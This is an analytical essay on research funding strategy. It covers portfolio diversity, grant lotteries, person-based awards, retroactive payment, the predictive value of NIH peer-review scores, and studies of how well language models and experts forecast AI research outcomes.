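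The danger also depends on assuming that scientists always use whichever treatment currently looks better and never test the other just to learn. If a funder paid one laboratory to keep testing the new treatment whatever the early results, all three laboratories could share their data and still discover the mistake. This seems a much better remedy than secrecy.

Variety can also last too long. Concept Cartography's *transient diversity* quotes a later paper by Zollman on preserving it by limiting the information scientists receive or by having them start with extreme opinions. Either method can help, but together they "make the diversity too stable", and the community does worse than with either one alone.

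### How far to reach

A portfolio can also vary in how far its questions lie from what people already know. In *A Quest for Knowledge*, the economists Christoph Carnehl and Johannes Schneider represent questions as points on a line. Neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers, so a known answer helps people guess the answers near it. Beyond the last known answer, the uncertainty of a guess grows with distance. Between two known answers a distance X apart, the uncertainty at distance d from one of them is d(X − d)/X. People act on a guess only if its uncertainty is below a limit, which can be set at 1.

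A discovery at a distance d beyond present knowledge, for d up to 4, is then worth d − d²/6. This value is highest, at 1.5, when d is 3. A nearer discovery improves too few guesses, and a more distant one leaves the guesses in between too vague.

A discovery at a distance of 6 is worth only 1.15 at first. But if the next researcher answers the question at the midpoint, the two resulting gaps of 3 are worth 3 in total. Two ordinary steps of 3 also add up to 3, and more of that value arrives early. So if research were free and always succeeded, there would be no reason to start with the distant question.

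Research is costly, though, and in the model the cost rises with uncertainty, so researchers left to themselves take shorter steps and sometimes fail. The table compares two starting points at one of the paper's cost levels, assuming the second researcher succeeds.

| Distance of first discovery | Value after it | Next question | Uncertainty of next question | Value after both discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
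| 3 | 1.50 | 2.1 further on | 2.1 | 2.87 |
| 6 | 1.15 | Halfway back | 1.5 | 3.00 |

The researcher who follows the distant discovery can reason from known answers on both sides, so the question is less uncertain and they are more likely to succeed.

Carnehl and Schneider prove that a distant question is the better one to start with only if the funder is patient and the cost of research is intermediate. If research is very expensive, the second researcher will probably fail anyway, so the funder should choose the question with the larger immediate value. The question can also be too distant. In a gap of 20, a question at distance 3 from the near end has an uncertainty of 2.55, only slightly less than the 3 it would have had without the distant discovery. If research is promising and the funder can intervene only rarely, it should fill an unfinished gap before opening another.

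In the main version of the model, the funder can order the first distant discovery at no cost and with no risk of failure. Carnehl and Schneider report that the conclusion still holds in their numerical work when they add costs. The model still treats all questions as equally important and assumes that everyone knows how far apart they are. It supports funding some distant questions that other researchers could connect to existing work, but not funding questions just because they are distant.

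### What variety costs

Each team that works on a rival approach leaves one fewer for the leading approach. Suppose the leading approach has a 60 percent chance of being right and a rival has a 10 percent chance, and they can't both be right. As before, each team on the right approach has a 50 percent chance of success. The first team on the leading approach adds 30 percentage points to the overall chance of success, the second adds 15, the third 7.5 and the fourth 3.75. The first team on the rival adds 5, which is more than the fourth team adds on the leading approach.

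A funder with three teams should therefore put them all on the leading approach, because moving the third team to the rival would lose 7.5 points and gain only 5. A funder with four teams should give one to the rival. Supporting a second approach becomes worthwhile when the leading one already has so many people that one more would add little.

This calculation relies on each extra team adding less than the one before. If the leading approach needs four teams to build a single machine, taking one away wastes the other three. It also relies on the rival being able to succeed where the leading approach fails. If both depend on the same doubtful assumption, funding the rival does little to raise the chance that at least one succeeds.

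Variety matters across the whole field rather than within one funder's budget. If other funders already support five teams on the leading approach, a sixth adds less than one point, so even a funder that can support only one team should back the rival. A small foundation can fund a single approach and still make the field more varied. In Alzheimer's research, this is a reason to back a rival to the amyloid hypothesis, provided the rival has a real chance of being right.

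A rival approach can also be worth keeping in case the leading one fails. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) discusses how hard it is in practice to move scientists from one method to another, and Myers found that even a modest change of topic takes millions of dollars. Suppose the leading approach has a 10 percent chance of collapsing each year, and rebuilding the rival from nothing would then cost 20 more than expanding an existing team. Keeping a small team going is worth about 2 a year, even if it discovers nothing in the meantime.

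The funder doesn't need a precise estimate of the rival's chances. In the example with four teams, the last team should go to the rival if its chance of being right is above 7.5 percent, so an adviser who puts it at 10 percent and one who puts it at 30 percent would make the same choice. Advisers may find it much harder to choose among several rivals, and some funders settle such cases by drawing lots.

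## Funding without a forecast: lotteries, people and payment after results

A funder that doubts its own rankings of proposals can instead draw lots among the acceptable ones, choose scientists and let them decide on the projects, or pay for results once they exist. Each method still requires a forecast, but the forecast may be cruder, or someone other than the funder may make it.

### Drawing lots above a quality line

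Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, argued that review panels can't rank proposals accurately enough to find the best ones. They proposed what is now usually called a partial lottery. The funder sets a quality line, reviewers decide which proposals clear it, and the funder draws from those at random until the money runs out.

*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among the funders that do this. Some funders also set a second, higher line and fund everything above it automatically. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only to break ties.

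A draw is worthwhile when a finer ranking would add less value than the panel time it takes. Suppose 60 proposals are good enough to fund, the funder can afford 20, and the 60 are worth 10 each on average. If the panel spent another week ranking them, its top 20 might be worth 10.5 each. Drawing lots would then lose 20 × 0.5 = 10 in research value, so it is the better method if the panel's week is worth more than that.

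The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its Small Research Grants of up to £10,000 by lottery since 2022. Applications have risen from about 600 a round to over 1,100, according to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), and about 60 percent of them meet the quality threshold for the draw. In the 2025–26 round, the Academy made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications. If the usual 60 percent met the threshold, each of those had about a one in three chance of a grant.

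The draw itself seems to have attracted many of the new applicants. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, used data from the Academy's grants and two of its fellowships, and found that the switch brought in about 500 more applicants a year. This increase also has drawbacks, because reviewers still have to check every application against the quality threshold, and most of the extra applicants write a proposal but don't get funded.

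Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage submitted 13 percent of applications and received 11 percent of awards before the change, compared with 19 and 17 percent afterwards. The gap between applications and awards is still two points, so their share of awards rose because they made up more of the applicants, not because of how the Academy chose among them. A draw can't correct bias in deciding who qualifies for it. NERC (2025), the UK's environmental science funder, makes the same point about its own lottery. It found slightly less bias than in the schemes the lottery replaced, but the difference was small and depended heavily on the result of the particular draw.

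A funder can save more work by drawing lots before it asks for full proposals. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, studied a German foundation that funds new ideas in university teaching. In 2024 the foundation received 6,033 short statements of interest, drew 500 of them by lot, invited full proposals from those applicants, and funded 152 projects after peer review. A short statement took an applicant and any collaborators about 11 hours, and a full proposal about 72.

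Luebber and colleagues estimate that the whole process cost €4.2 million, 68 percent less than the €13.1 million ordinary peer review would have cost. They simulated ordinary review by asking applicants how likely they would have been to write a full proposal without the draw. They also report that women's share of awards rose from 38 to about 47 percent, but the earlier round was first come, first served, so the rise doesn't show that a lottery does better than ordinary review.

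Applicants to the German scheme split almost evenly on whether they preferred it to conventional review. New Zealand's applicants were more favourable. Times Higher Education reports that 63 percent of 126 respondents approved of the lottery there and 25 percent did not. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that the head of the British Academy has also noticed rejected applicants accepting the outcome more readily.

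### What a draw throws away

The main objection to a lottery is that it ignores useful information. A proposal that every reviewer thought excellent can lose to one that barely cleared the line. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested how much reviewers' scores could add, using 10,625 papers that a machine learning conference had rejected. Wang compared the papers that different rules would have chosen if there had been room for a few more. Those with the highest average scores later received more citations than those chosen at random.

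Wang also tested the idea behind the golden ticket, which lets one enthusiastic reviewer overrule the rest of a panel. For extra places equal to 10 percent of the accepted papers, choosing papers with a lone strong supporter did about as well as drawing lots, while ranking by average score did almost 8 percentile points better.

These were papers, not grant proposals, and Wang's lottery drew from all the rejected papers, including the hopeless ones. The result is therefore a good argument for setting a minimum standard of quality, but it is much weaker evidence about a lottery limited to proposals that meet that standard.

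The line lets a tiny difference in score decide whether a proposal enters the draw, although lotteries were supposed to make such differences matter less. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) used real scores from two conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation. It found that under existing designs, changing one reviewer's score by one point could change an applicant's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points.

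Goldberg and colleagues propose letting the chance of selection rise steadily with the score:

chance = w × score + b,

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. The funder chooses w, and b is whatever makes the chances add up to the number of awards. Suppose four proposals with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 compete for two awards. With w = 2, b has to be −0.6, and the chances are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. A smaller w brings the result closer to an equal draw, and a larger one brings it closer to an ordinary ranking. This method requires more trust in the scores than a simple draw does, since a difference of 0.3 has to mean roughly the same thing anywhere on the scale.

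### What a draw can teach

Funders normally learn little by comparing the scientists they funded with those they rejected, because they chose the first group for being better. Jacob and Lefgren had to rely on applicants close to the funding line. In a lottery, only chance separates the winners from the losers, so any systematic difference in what they do later comes from the grant. Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *Reply to "Funding by Lottery"*, welcomed the opportunity to compare the two groups, though they strongly suspected the comparison would show that losing hurts productivity.

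The first such study used New Zealand's lottery, which began in 2013. The study followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years, according to HERC, an Oxford health economics group whose researchers took part. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers and received 1.06 times as many citations. The uncertainty was large, and the true ratio for papers could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.67 to 1.39.

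The study therefore couldn't have detected an effect like the 7 percent that Jacob and Lefgren found for standard grants. If other researchers' output varies as much, detecting 7 percent reliably would take roughly 5,000 people. The British Academy's draw has about 700 entrants a year, so reaching that number would take seven or eight years, although grants of £10,000 may have smaller effects. Even then, the comparison would measure the average benefit of a grant to people above the line, and would probably miss a benefit that came mainly from one discovery in a thousand.

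### Funding people

Funders can also avoid ranking projects by ranking scientists instead. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, prefers to invest in "people, not projects". The Scientist's *New HHMI Investigator Cohort Announced* describes 33 scientists who each received $9 million over seven years, with the possibility of renewal. They can change direction whenever they like. A standard NIH grant pays for a project the scientist has described in advance, and comes up for renewal sooner.

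HHMI chooses scientists who are already doing very well, so comparing them with ordinary NIH grantees would be a poor way to measure the effect of its awards. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) instead compared them with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They used each scientist's record to estimate the probability of an HHMI appointment, and weighted the scientists so that the two groups looked alike beforehand. Then they compared how each group's output changed.

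| Type of paper | HHMI scientists compared with similar NIH-funded scientists |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39 percent more |
| Papers in the top 1 percent by citations | 96 percent more |
| Papers cited less than the scientist's own least-cited earlier work | 35 percent more |

The HHMI scientists' flops rose by about as much as their total output, so any given paper was no more likely to flop, although Azoulay and colleagues took the extra flops as a sign that the scientists were taking more risks. The share of their papers in the top 1 percent rose by about 41 percent (1.96/1.39). Their research also moved towards new topics, which is better evidence than the flops that they were exploring.

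The weighting could only balance what was in the scientists' records. HHMI's judges may have seen promise that wasn't in the records, and an HHMI appointment may itself attract citations. The awards are also large, at about $1 million a year according to the blog Nintil, well above a typical NIH grant. The study therefore supports the whole package of money, time and freedom, but can't show how much each part contributed.

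The NIH also makes awards of this kind, and its *Investigator-Focused Awards* listed five programmes in July 2026. One NIH institute offered scientists longer grants and fewer applications in exchange for somewhat less money. The Good Science Project cites unpublished data from 2022 in which these scientists had "slightly higher productivity and citations" than comparable holders of standard grants. The difference is much smaller than HHMI's, which suggests that money or selection explains a good part of HHMI's success. A few years of citations might also miss the unusual discoveries these awards are meant to encourage.

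Critics of funding people object that it rewards past success and so favours scientists who are already established. Winning one grant also makes winning later ones more likely, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* reports that the effect held in a comparison of applicants who narrowly won funding with others of similar quality who narrowly missed it. A strong record therefore partly reflects earlier funding, and a funder who relies on it will keep rewarding some people for early luck.

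Azoulay and colleagues can't answer this objection, because everyone in their study had already stood out. Their results show what happens when a funder gives excellent scientists more freedom, but they don't cover newcomers. A funder could reduce the advantage of early luck by giving many newcomers the same small grant, perhaps by lottery, and then comparing them only with one another when awarding larger grants.

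### Payment after results

A funder can also pay for research after it has succeeded. Prizes are the oldest way to do this. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a practical way to find longitude at sea, and didn't have to guess whether an astronomer or a clockmaker would find one. The clockmaker John Harrison built an accurate enough timekeeper, then spent years arguing with the judges about whether he had met the terms.

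Prizes work best for threshold goals that someone can describe in advance. They would be of little use for the worm study, where nobody knows what there is to find. Paul Christiano suggested a more flexible arrangement called certificates of impact. Anyone who completes a useful project can issue a certificate for it and sell all or part of the certificate. A buyer should be willing to pay as much for the certificate as they would have paid to make the project happen.

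The attraction is that different people can do the work, put up the money and judge the result. Investors could pay for a malaria vaccine project in return for its certificates, then sell these to a philanthropist if the vaccine worked. The investors would make the forecast instead of the philanthropist, and they would lose their own money if they were wrong.

The philanthropist may pay for work that would have happened anyway. If physicists produce useful cosmology as a by-product of other research, cosmology funders who buy the certificates get nothing extra for their money. The payment might still do some good if it persuaded the physicists to write up results they would otherwise have left unpublished.

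### Who can afford to wait

Suppose a project costs 10 and has a 10 percent chance of being valued at 150 by judges after ten years. A funder will pay that amount if it is, and nothing otherwise, so the expected payment is 15. For an investor who needs a return of 8 percent a year, that payment is worth only about 7 today (15 / 1.08¹⁰). This is less than the project costs, so the investor refuses.

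| Return the investor needs each year | Expected payment in today's money | Longest wait that covers the cost | Payment for success needed after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 12.3 | 20.5 years | 122 |
| 4 percent | 10.1 | 10.3 years | 148 |
| 8 percent | 6.9 | 5.3 years | 216 |
| 12 percent | 4.8 | 3.6 years | 311 |

A government that borrows cheaply or a patient charity with an endowment could take on this project, but most private investors couldn't. A researcher with no savings couldn't either, even if they were sure of success, because they would have to pay rent during the ten years. Payment after results therefore favours people who already have savings, unless someone lends money to the others.

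Investors also need to back many projects at once. If someone backs ten projects like this one, there is a 35 percent chance that all of them fail. Investors must also believe the funder will still exist and keep its promise. If they see a one in three chance that it won't, the expected payment falls from about 7 to less than 5.

The funder can make up for the delay by adding interest. If it promises 150 plus 8 percent a year, a success pays 324 after ten years, and the expected payment is again worth 15 today. The interest need not burden the funder if it sets the money aside at the start and earns 8 percent on it. Alternatively, the funder could pay 4 of the project's cost in advance. The investor would then cover the other 6, which an expected payment worth about 7 today would justify, but the funder would have to choose which projects receive the advance.

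For the slowest research, no realistic payment would be large enough. Many of the neglected papers that Ke and colleagues found took more than fifty years to become influential. At 8 percent a year, an investor would need to be paid about 47 times the original cost after fifty years even if success were certain, and about 470 times if the chance were one in ten.

### How retroactive funders have judged value

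Few funders have tried retroactive payment, and those that have mostly paid for work that shows its value quickly. In *Certificates of impact*, Christiano and Grace (2015) offered to buy certificates for completed projects. They asked sellers to base their price on how much money they would accept to do something else equally useful. The charity Noora Health, which teaches new mothers in South Asia to care for their babies, sold a digital token in 2021 for about $5.2 million. But Leo (2023) points out in an encyclopedia entry on the idea that the bidders were paying for the prospect of future benefits, whereas Christiano wanted buyers to pay for benefits already achieved.

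Optimism, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, has run larger rounds for people who had already built software or written guides that others could use freely. In 2021 it divided $1 million among 58 projects. A group of 22 voters chose the amounts by quadratic voting, in which giving a project n votes uses n² of a voter's credits. Three votes for one project therefore use as many credits as one vote for each of nine projects, which gives voters a reason to save their votes for what they care about most.

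A later round, which ended in early 2024, shared out 30 million of the network's own tokens among 501 projects. Each voter proposed amounts for the projects they had looked at, and the awards depended on the median proposal. Using the median stops one voter from inflating an award, but it can also leave a project with nothing when voters disagree about its value. If five of nine voters think a project is worth nothing and four think it is worth 100, the median is 0 and the average is about 44. A project also needed proposals from at least 17 voters, which put specialised work that few of them understood at a disadvantage.

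Voters disagreed about whether projects that already had revenue or investors should receive less. Paying these projects less leaves more money for people who couldn't continue without it. But if builders expect this, they have less reason to raise money early, and investors have less reason to supply it. Paying for value alone keeps the original promise, but may give money to projects that don't need it.

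Even if later judges made no errors, paying for results could encourage reckless research, because investors can't lose more than they put in. Suppose a project is equally likely to do $100 of good or $100 of harm. Its expected value is zero, but its certificate is worth $50 on average, because it sells for $100 if the project succeeds and nothing if it does harm. Some advocates of certificates would therefore cap the payment at the value people expected the project to have before it began. Under that rule, this project's certificate would be worth nothing, but the funder would again need a forecast.

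## How well experts and AI models predict which research will pay off

Funders should rank proposals and pay for the best if reviewers can tell in advance which projects will turn out well, but lotteries and broad portfolios look better if they can't. Most of the evidence comes from the NIH, whose panels have scored grant applications for decades. Two teams analysed the same NIH records and reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

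### Reviewers' scores and later citations

Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied 137,215 research project grants that the NIH funded from 1980 to 2008. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* presents their 2015 paper with notes. Each NIH application gets a percentile score that ranks it against others the same panel has reviewed, where 0 is the best. The NIH's institutes fund applications roughly in that order until the money runs out. Li and Agha compared each grant's score with the papers it produced over the next five years, and with the citations those papers received by the end of 2013.

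Li and Agha checked whether scores still predicted results among applicants with similar records, because panels might give good scores to famous applicants, who would have done well anyway. The table shows how results differed when a score was one standard deviation (about ten percentile points) worse.

| What the comparison holds constant | Publications | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.6 percent fewer | 18.6 percent fewer |
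| Panel, year and NIH institute | 8.8 percent fewer | 19.6 percent fewer |
| Also the applicant's publication record | 7.4 percent fewer | 15.2 percent fewer |
| Also degrees, experience, earlier grants, employer, gender and ethnicity | 7.3 percent fewer | 14.8 percent fewer |

Most of the link between scores and citations remains in the last row, so the panels seem to have noticed something that wasn't on the applicant's CV. The link was stronger for the biggest successes. A score one standard deviation worse went with 22 percent fewer papers in the top 0.1 percent by citations and 14 percent fewer patents. Predicting the biggest successes matters because citations are heavy-tailed. The median grant's papers received 116 citations, and the average grant's received 291. However, the scores didn't help to screen out papers that hardly anyone would cite.

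Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that range, the score accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in citations. In random pairs of one grant with more citations than the median and one with fewer, the more cited grant had the better score only 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a score of 0, the best possible, 17 percent produced no citations. Fang and Casadevall had already proposed grant lotteries, and they took these results as support for choosing at random within the top 20 percent.

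### How both findings can be right

One explanation is that reviewers can tell strong proposals from weak ones but can't rank the strong ones. Fang and colleagues interpret the evidence roughly this way. They accept that scores carry some information over the whole range, and that grants scoring 2 or better received more citations than the rest, but they consider most of the others in the top 20 percent indistinguishable.

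Li and Agha's results fit this only in part, because they found that scores distinguished best between the top-rated grants. Grants scored near 0, the best score, produced 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1 percent than grants scored near 10, a difference as large as the average number of such papers per grant. There was almost no difference between scores of 20 and 30. Reviewers therefore seem able to recognise a few outstanding proposals but to have much more trouble ranking the rest. This supports funding the very best proposals automatically and choosing among the others by lottery.

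"Indistinguishable" is also too strong. Fang and colleagues looked for scores at which grants did significantly better than all those with worse scores, including the group one point worse. With about 5,000 grants at each score, citations vary so much that neighbouring groups would have to differ by about 24 citations for a standard test to detect the difference. The overall trend is only about 10 citations per point, so the test would find no significant difference between neighbouring groups even if citations declined steadily from a score of 3 to a score of 20.

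The two teams also measured different things. Li and Agha measured the average difference between grants with better and worse scores, while Fang and colleagues measured how much of the total variation the scores explain. According to the trend Fang and colleagues found, grants scoring 5 would average 96 more citations than grants scoring 15, about a third of the average for all grants. But citations for grants with the same score have a standard deviation of about 600, so the score is a poor predictor of any one grant's citations.

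For an applicant near the funding line, the decision is therefore already close to a lottery. A funder with hundreds of grants still benefits from the average difference. If it can afford half of the applications in the top 20 percent, taking the better-scored half instead of drawing lots will improve its grants' average score by about five points. Li and Agha's estimate for grants from the same panel and year implies that these grants would receive about 11 percent more citations. The funder can weigh that gain against the reviewers' time.

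### Smaller studies and their shared limits

Fang and colleagues also describe a study of 1,492 grants from the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute. It found no correlation between review scores and later publications or citations. In a follow-up, the institute's researchers found that applicants' earlier publications predicted citations better than the scores did. This supports funding people instead of projects, although in Li and Agha's much larger sample the scores added information beyond the applicant's record.

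A study of just over 400 grant renewals at another NIH institute also found no correlation, but this is weaker evidence. The correlation in Fang and colleagues' data is only about 0.09, which a study of 400 grants would miss about half the time. The heart institute's sample was large enough that it would probably have revealed a correlation of that size.

All of these studies use publications and citations as a proxy for value, so they miss papers that people recognise only decades later. They also can't show what the rejected projects would have achieved. Li and Agha think the NIH probably isn't systematically rejecting the best ideas, because among the grants it funded, those with better scores tended to have better results. But this assumes the same pattern holds among proposals nobody carried out.

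Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, argue that funded grants are a poor sample for testing reviewers. The NIH's institutes negotiate with applicants to fix problems that reviewers found, so the finished project may differ from the one the panel scored. The few applications funded despite worse scores also aren't typical of applications with those scores. For example, in Li and Agha's data, among the 1 percent of grants that the NIH funded despite scores worse than 50, worse scores went with more citations, presumably because officials had seen something in those proposals that the panels had missed.

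Funded grants also cover only a narrow range of scores, which makes the scores look less predictive than they would across all applications. Height is similarly a poor predictor of who will win among professional basketball players, because nearly all of them are tall. If applications follow a bell curve and the same relationship holds throughout, a standard correction suggests that a score explaining 0.8 percent of the variation in outcomes among the top fifth would explain about 3.5 percent among all applications. That would still leave nearly all of the variation unexplained.

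### Predicting which AI method will win

AI research allows a more direct test, because many experiments finish within hours or months and produce a score that everyone can see. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers. Each pair came with a goal, such as getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training. The forecaster had to say which method had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks (standard tests for comparing methods).

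Wen and colleagues trained the language model GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers. It then predicted 77 percent of 1,585 newer pairs correctly, compared with about 52 percent without the training. They asked the model about each pair twice, in both orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed separately each time would therefore score 25 percent, while one that guessed once per pair and repeated that guess would score 50 percent. The untrained model may have had more skill than its 52 percent suggests.

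They also recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 of the pairs. The majority vote of the five was right on 22 pairs (48.9 percent), and the trained model was right on 29 (64.4 percent). Counting only the researcher who turned out to be most accurate in each topic raised the human score to 60 percent. The researchers spent only nine minutes on each judgement. With only 45 pairs, the model's true accuracy on such pairs could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 77 percent. The results are better evidence that experts find the task hard than that the model beats them by a wide margin.

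Published papers are also an unusual sample, since researchers often don't publish methods that failed. Wen and colleagues therefore tested the model on 33 pairs from unpublished projects, each comparing a new idea with an existing method. The model got 21 right, or 63.6 percent. Coin flips would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time.

### Rating ideas before and after the work

Funders usually have to judge a written proposal without knowing whether the method works. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well such judgements predict ratings of the finished work. Reviewers had already rated 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, 19 by human experts and 24 by an AI system. The study assigned these ideas at random, within each person's preferred topics, to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying them out and writing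 up the results. A group of 58 reviewers rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of 10.

| Quality rated | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

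The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the work was done, and lower on every measure afterward. Their scores fell significantly more, but the final difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Nobody had selected the ideas for their high ratings, so the optimizer's curse doesn't explain the fall.

Si and colleagues looked for an explanation in the reviewers' comments. Before the projects began, reviewers often assumed the method would succeed and rarely examined the details of the experiments. Afterwards, they noticed weak results, missing comparisons with existing methods and heavy computing requirements. Some of the AI ideas had also proposed large studies with human judges, which the researchers replaced with cheaper automatic evaluations. But leaving out the six affected projects didn't change the conclusions.

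The human ideas kept roughly the same average on three of the four measures, but reviewers couldn't tell which of them would do well. Across both groups and all four measures, the correlation between an idea's ratings before and after the work ranged from about −0.4 to 0.2. With only 19 ideas in one group and 24 in the other, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The after-work ratings are also opinions, although the reviewers had seen real results. The study shows a clear bias towards one kind of proposal, but gives only a rough estimate of how well reviewers can rank proposals of the same kind.

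### Results from 2026

A model may learn to predict results in one field without becoming a good judge of research in general. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a small model to predict which of two methods for processing language would get better results. It was right on 77 percent of new pairs, compared with 61 percent for GPT-5, a much larger model without this training. On pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, both scored about 46 percent. That is still better than chance, which is 25 percent because a model had to choose the correct method in both orders. The pairs from other fields were newer and included some with closer results, so the change of field may not explain the whole drop.

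Records of similar experiments seem to help a great deal. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a model records from three language-model training projects, then asked it to choose experiments for a fourth. The records cut its regret by 78 percent. In tests with 13 models, adding such knowledge could improve the rankings more than switching models did.

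Newer models can also predict the size of an effect with some success. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models to predict how 269 changes to machine learning programs would affect their scores. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82 percent of the time, and its predictions shared 49 percent of their variation with the results. Bansal and colleagues estimate that a researcher who ran only this model's top-ranked idea would get about 70 percent of the gain from the best available idea. All five models underestimated large effects.

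The test was probably easier than choosing among real proposals. Bansal and colleagues got half the ideas by asking an AI model for plausible changes that would make the program worse, so the ideas varied more in quality than those a researcher would normally face. The NIH data have the opposite problem. But Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so some apparent errors may be due to luck in the training run.

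Models can also use their predictions to choose experiments well. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts the same eight research problems and the same AI assistant to do the programming. Opus 5.5 used computing time about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each problem (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). In a separate test on 1,173 experiments, models had closed about half the gap between a naive forecast, which repeated the previous experiment's score, and the best accuracy that random variation would allow.

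These problems came with a clear measure of success, which many research projects lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half. Four problems are too few to measure the drop reliably, but the result suggests that some of the models' skill depends on knowing how their work will be scored.

Models also often approve bad proposals. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a machine learning conference, with the results removed. Under ordinary instructions, the models approved 74 percent of the proposals from papers that reviewers had judged unsound. Stricter instructions reduced this to 20 percent, but the models then approved only 36 percent of the sound ones. The reviewers had seen the results, which may have made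 some flaws easier to spot. But when experts judged 327 of the proposals without results, the models still approved 65 percent of those the experts considered unsound.

AI safety research often has no agreed result to predict, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models with experienced researchers on 92 pairs of safety proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60 percent of the time. Other researchers did so an estimated 77 percent of the time, but Baig and colleagues had kept only pairs with strong preferences and a large gap in scores. Before discussion and selection, agreement among researchers was 53 percent. Nobody carried out the projects, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might sometimes have been right.

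### From short-term results to long-term value

Skill at predicting experimental results could also help in predicting long-term value, because a method usually has to work before it can matter. Someone who can spot experiments that will fail should waste less time on them, whatever the final goal.

Choosing a problem worth solving may take a different skill from predicting results. A good forecaster may know that one method will beat another by 2 percent without knowing whether the improvement matters. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that *TasteVal* doesn't test the ability to choose problems, and *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) likewise separates predicting a result from choosing what to study next.

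The forecasters in these experiments could also learn from thousands of finished comparisons, whereas nobody has thousands of recent projects with known thirty-year outcomes. The weaker results in unfamiliar fields are a reason to doubt that the skill will transfer by itself. *TastyBench* tried a slightly longer-term measure by asking models which papers would gain citations faster. The models did badly, but the researchers suspect that citation speed is a poor proxy for good research. The evidence therefore supports using models to choose experiments within a project much more strongly than using them to choose between distant fields.

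A direct test would start with a large set of proposals, including ones that reviewers dislike. Experts and models would predict each project's results after one year and its value after twenty, and the organisers would seal the forecasts. The funder would then choose projects by lottery from the whole set, so that the forecasts couldn't affect which projects went ahead. Judges who hadn't seen the forecasts would compare the projects at both dates. If the forecasters who did best at one year also did best at twenty, and beat a simple forecast from the applicants' past records, that would show that skill at predicting early results extends to predicting long-term value.

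This test would be expensive, mainly because the funder would have to pay for some projects that look bad. If forecasts had a correlation of 0.19 with eventual value, as the corrected NIH figure implies, the test would need about 215 finished projects to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If the correlation were 0.1, the test would need about 780.

Researchers could already use old data to test predictions of long-term value. The NIH's grants from the early 1980s are more than forty years old, so researchers could check whether the scores that predicted early citations also predict citations after the twentieth year, though this would still leave out rejected applications. They could also train a model only on text from before a certain date and have it predict which of two old methods people would still be using ten years later. Wen and colleagues effectively imposed such a cutoff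 by testing on later papers. The main difficulty would be keeping later knowledge out of the training text and the descriptions of the methods.

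## How reliable hindsight is as a judge of research

Any test of forecasts compares them with a later judgement of what the research was worth, and that judgement can be wrong too. In the 1960s two US government agencies paid for studies of where useful inventions had come from. One agency's researchers gave almost no credit to research done without an application in mind, while the other's gave it most of the credit.

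### Tracing inventions to their sources

The Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1946 and 1963. To find out what it had gained, teams of engineers and scientists examined 20 weapons systems, including missiles, naval mines, a howitzer and a navigation satellite. Sherwin and Isenson explain in *Project Hindsight* that the teams compared new systems with systems that did a similar job 10 to 20 years earlier. The improvements came from many innovations, only 10 percent of which existed when engineers designed the older systems.

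The teams traced these innovations back no more than 20 years and counted 710 contributing events. They classified 91 percent as technology and 9 percent as science. Only 0.3 percent, or two events, came from undirected science, meaning research with no application in view.

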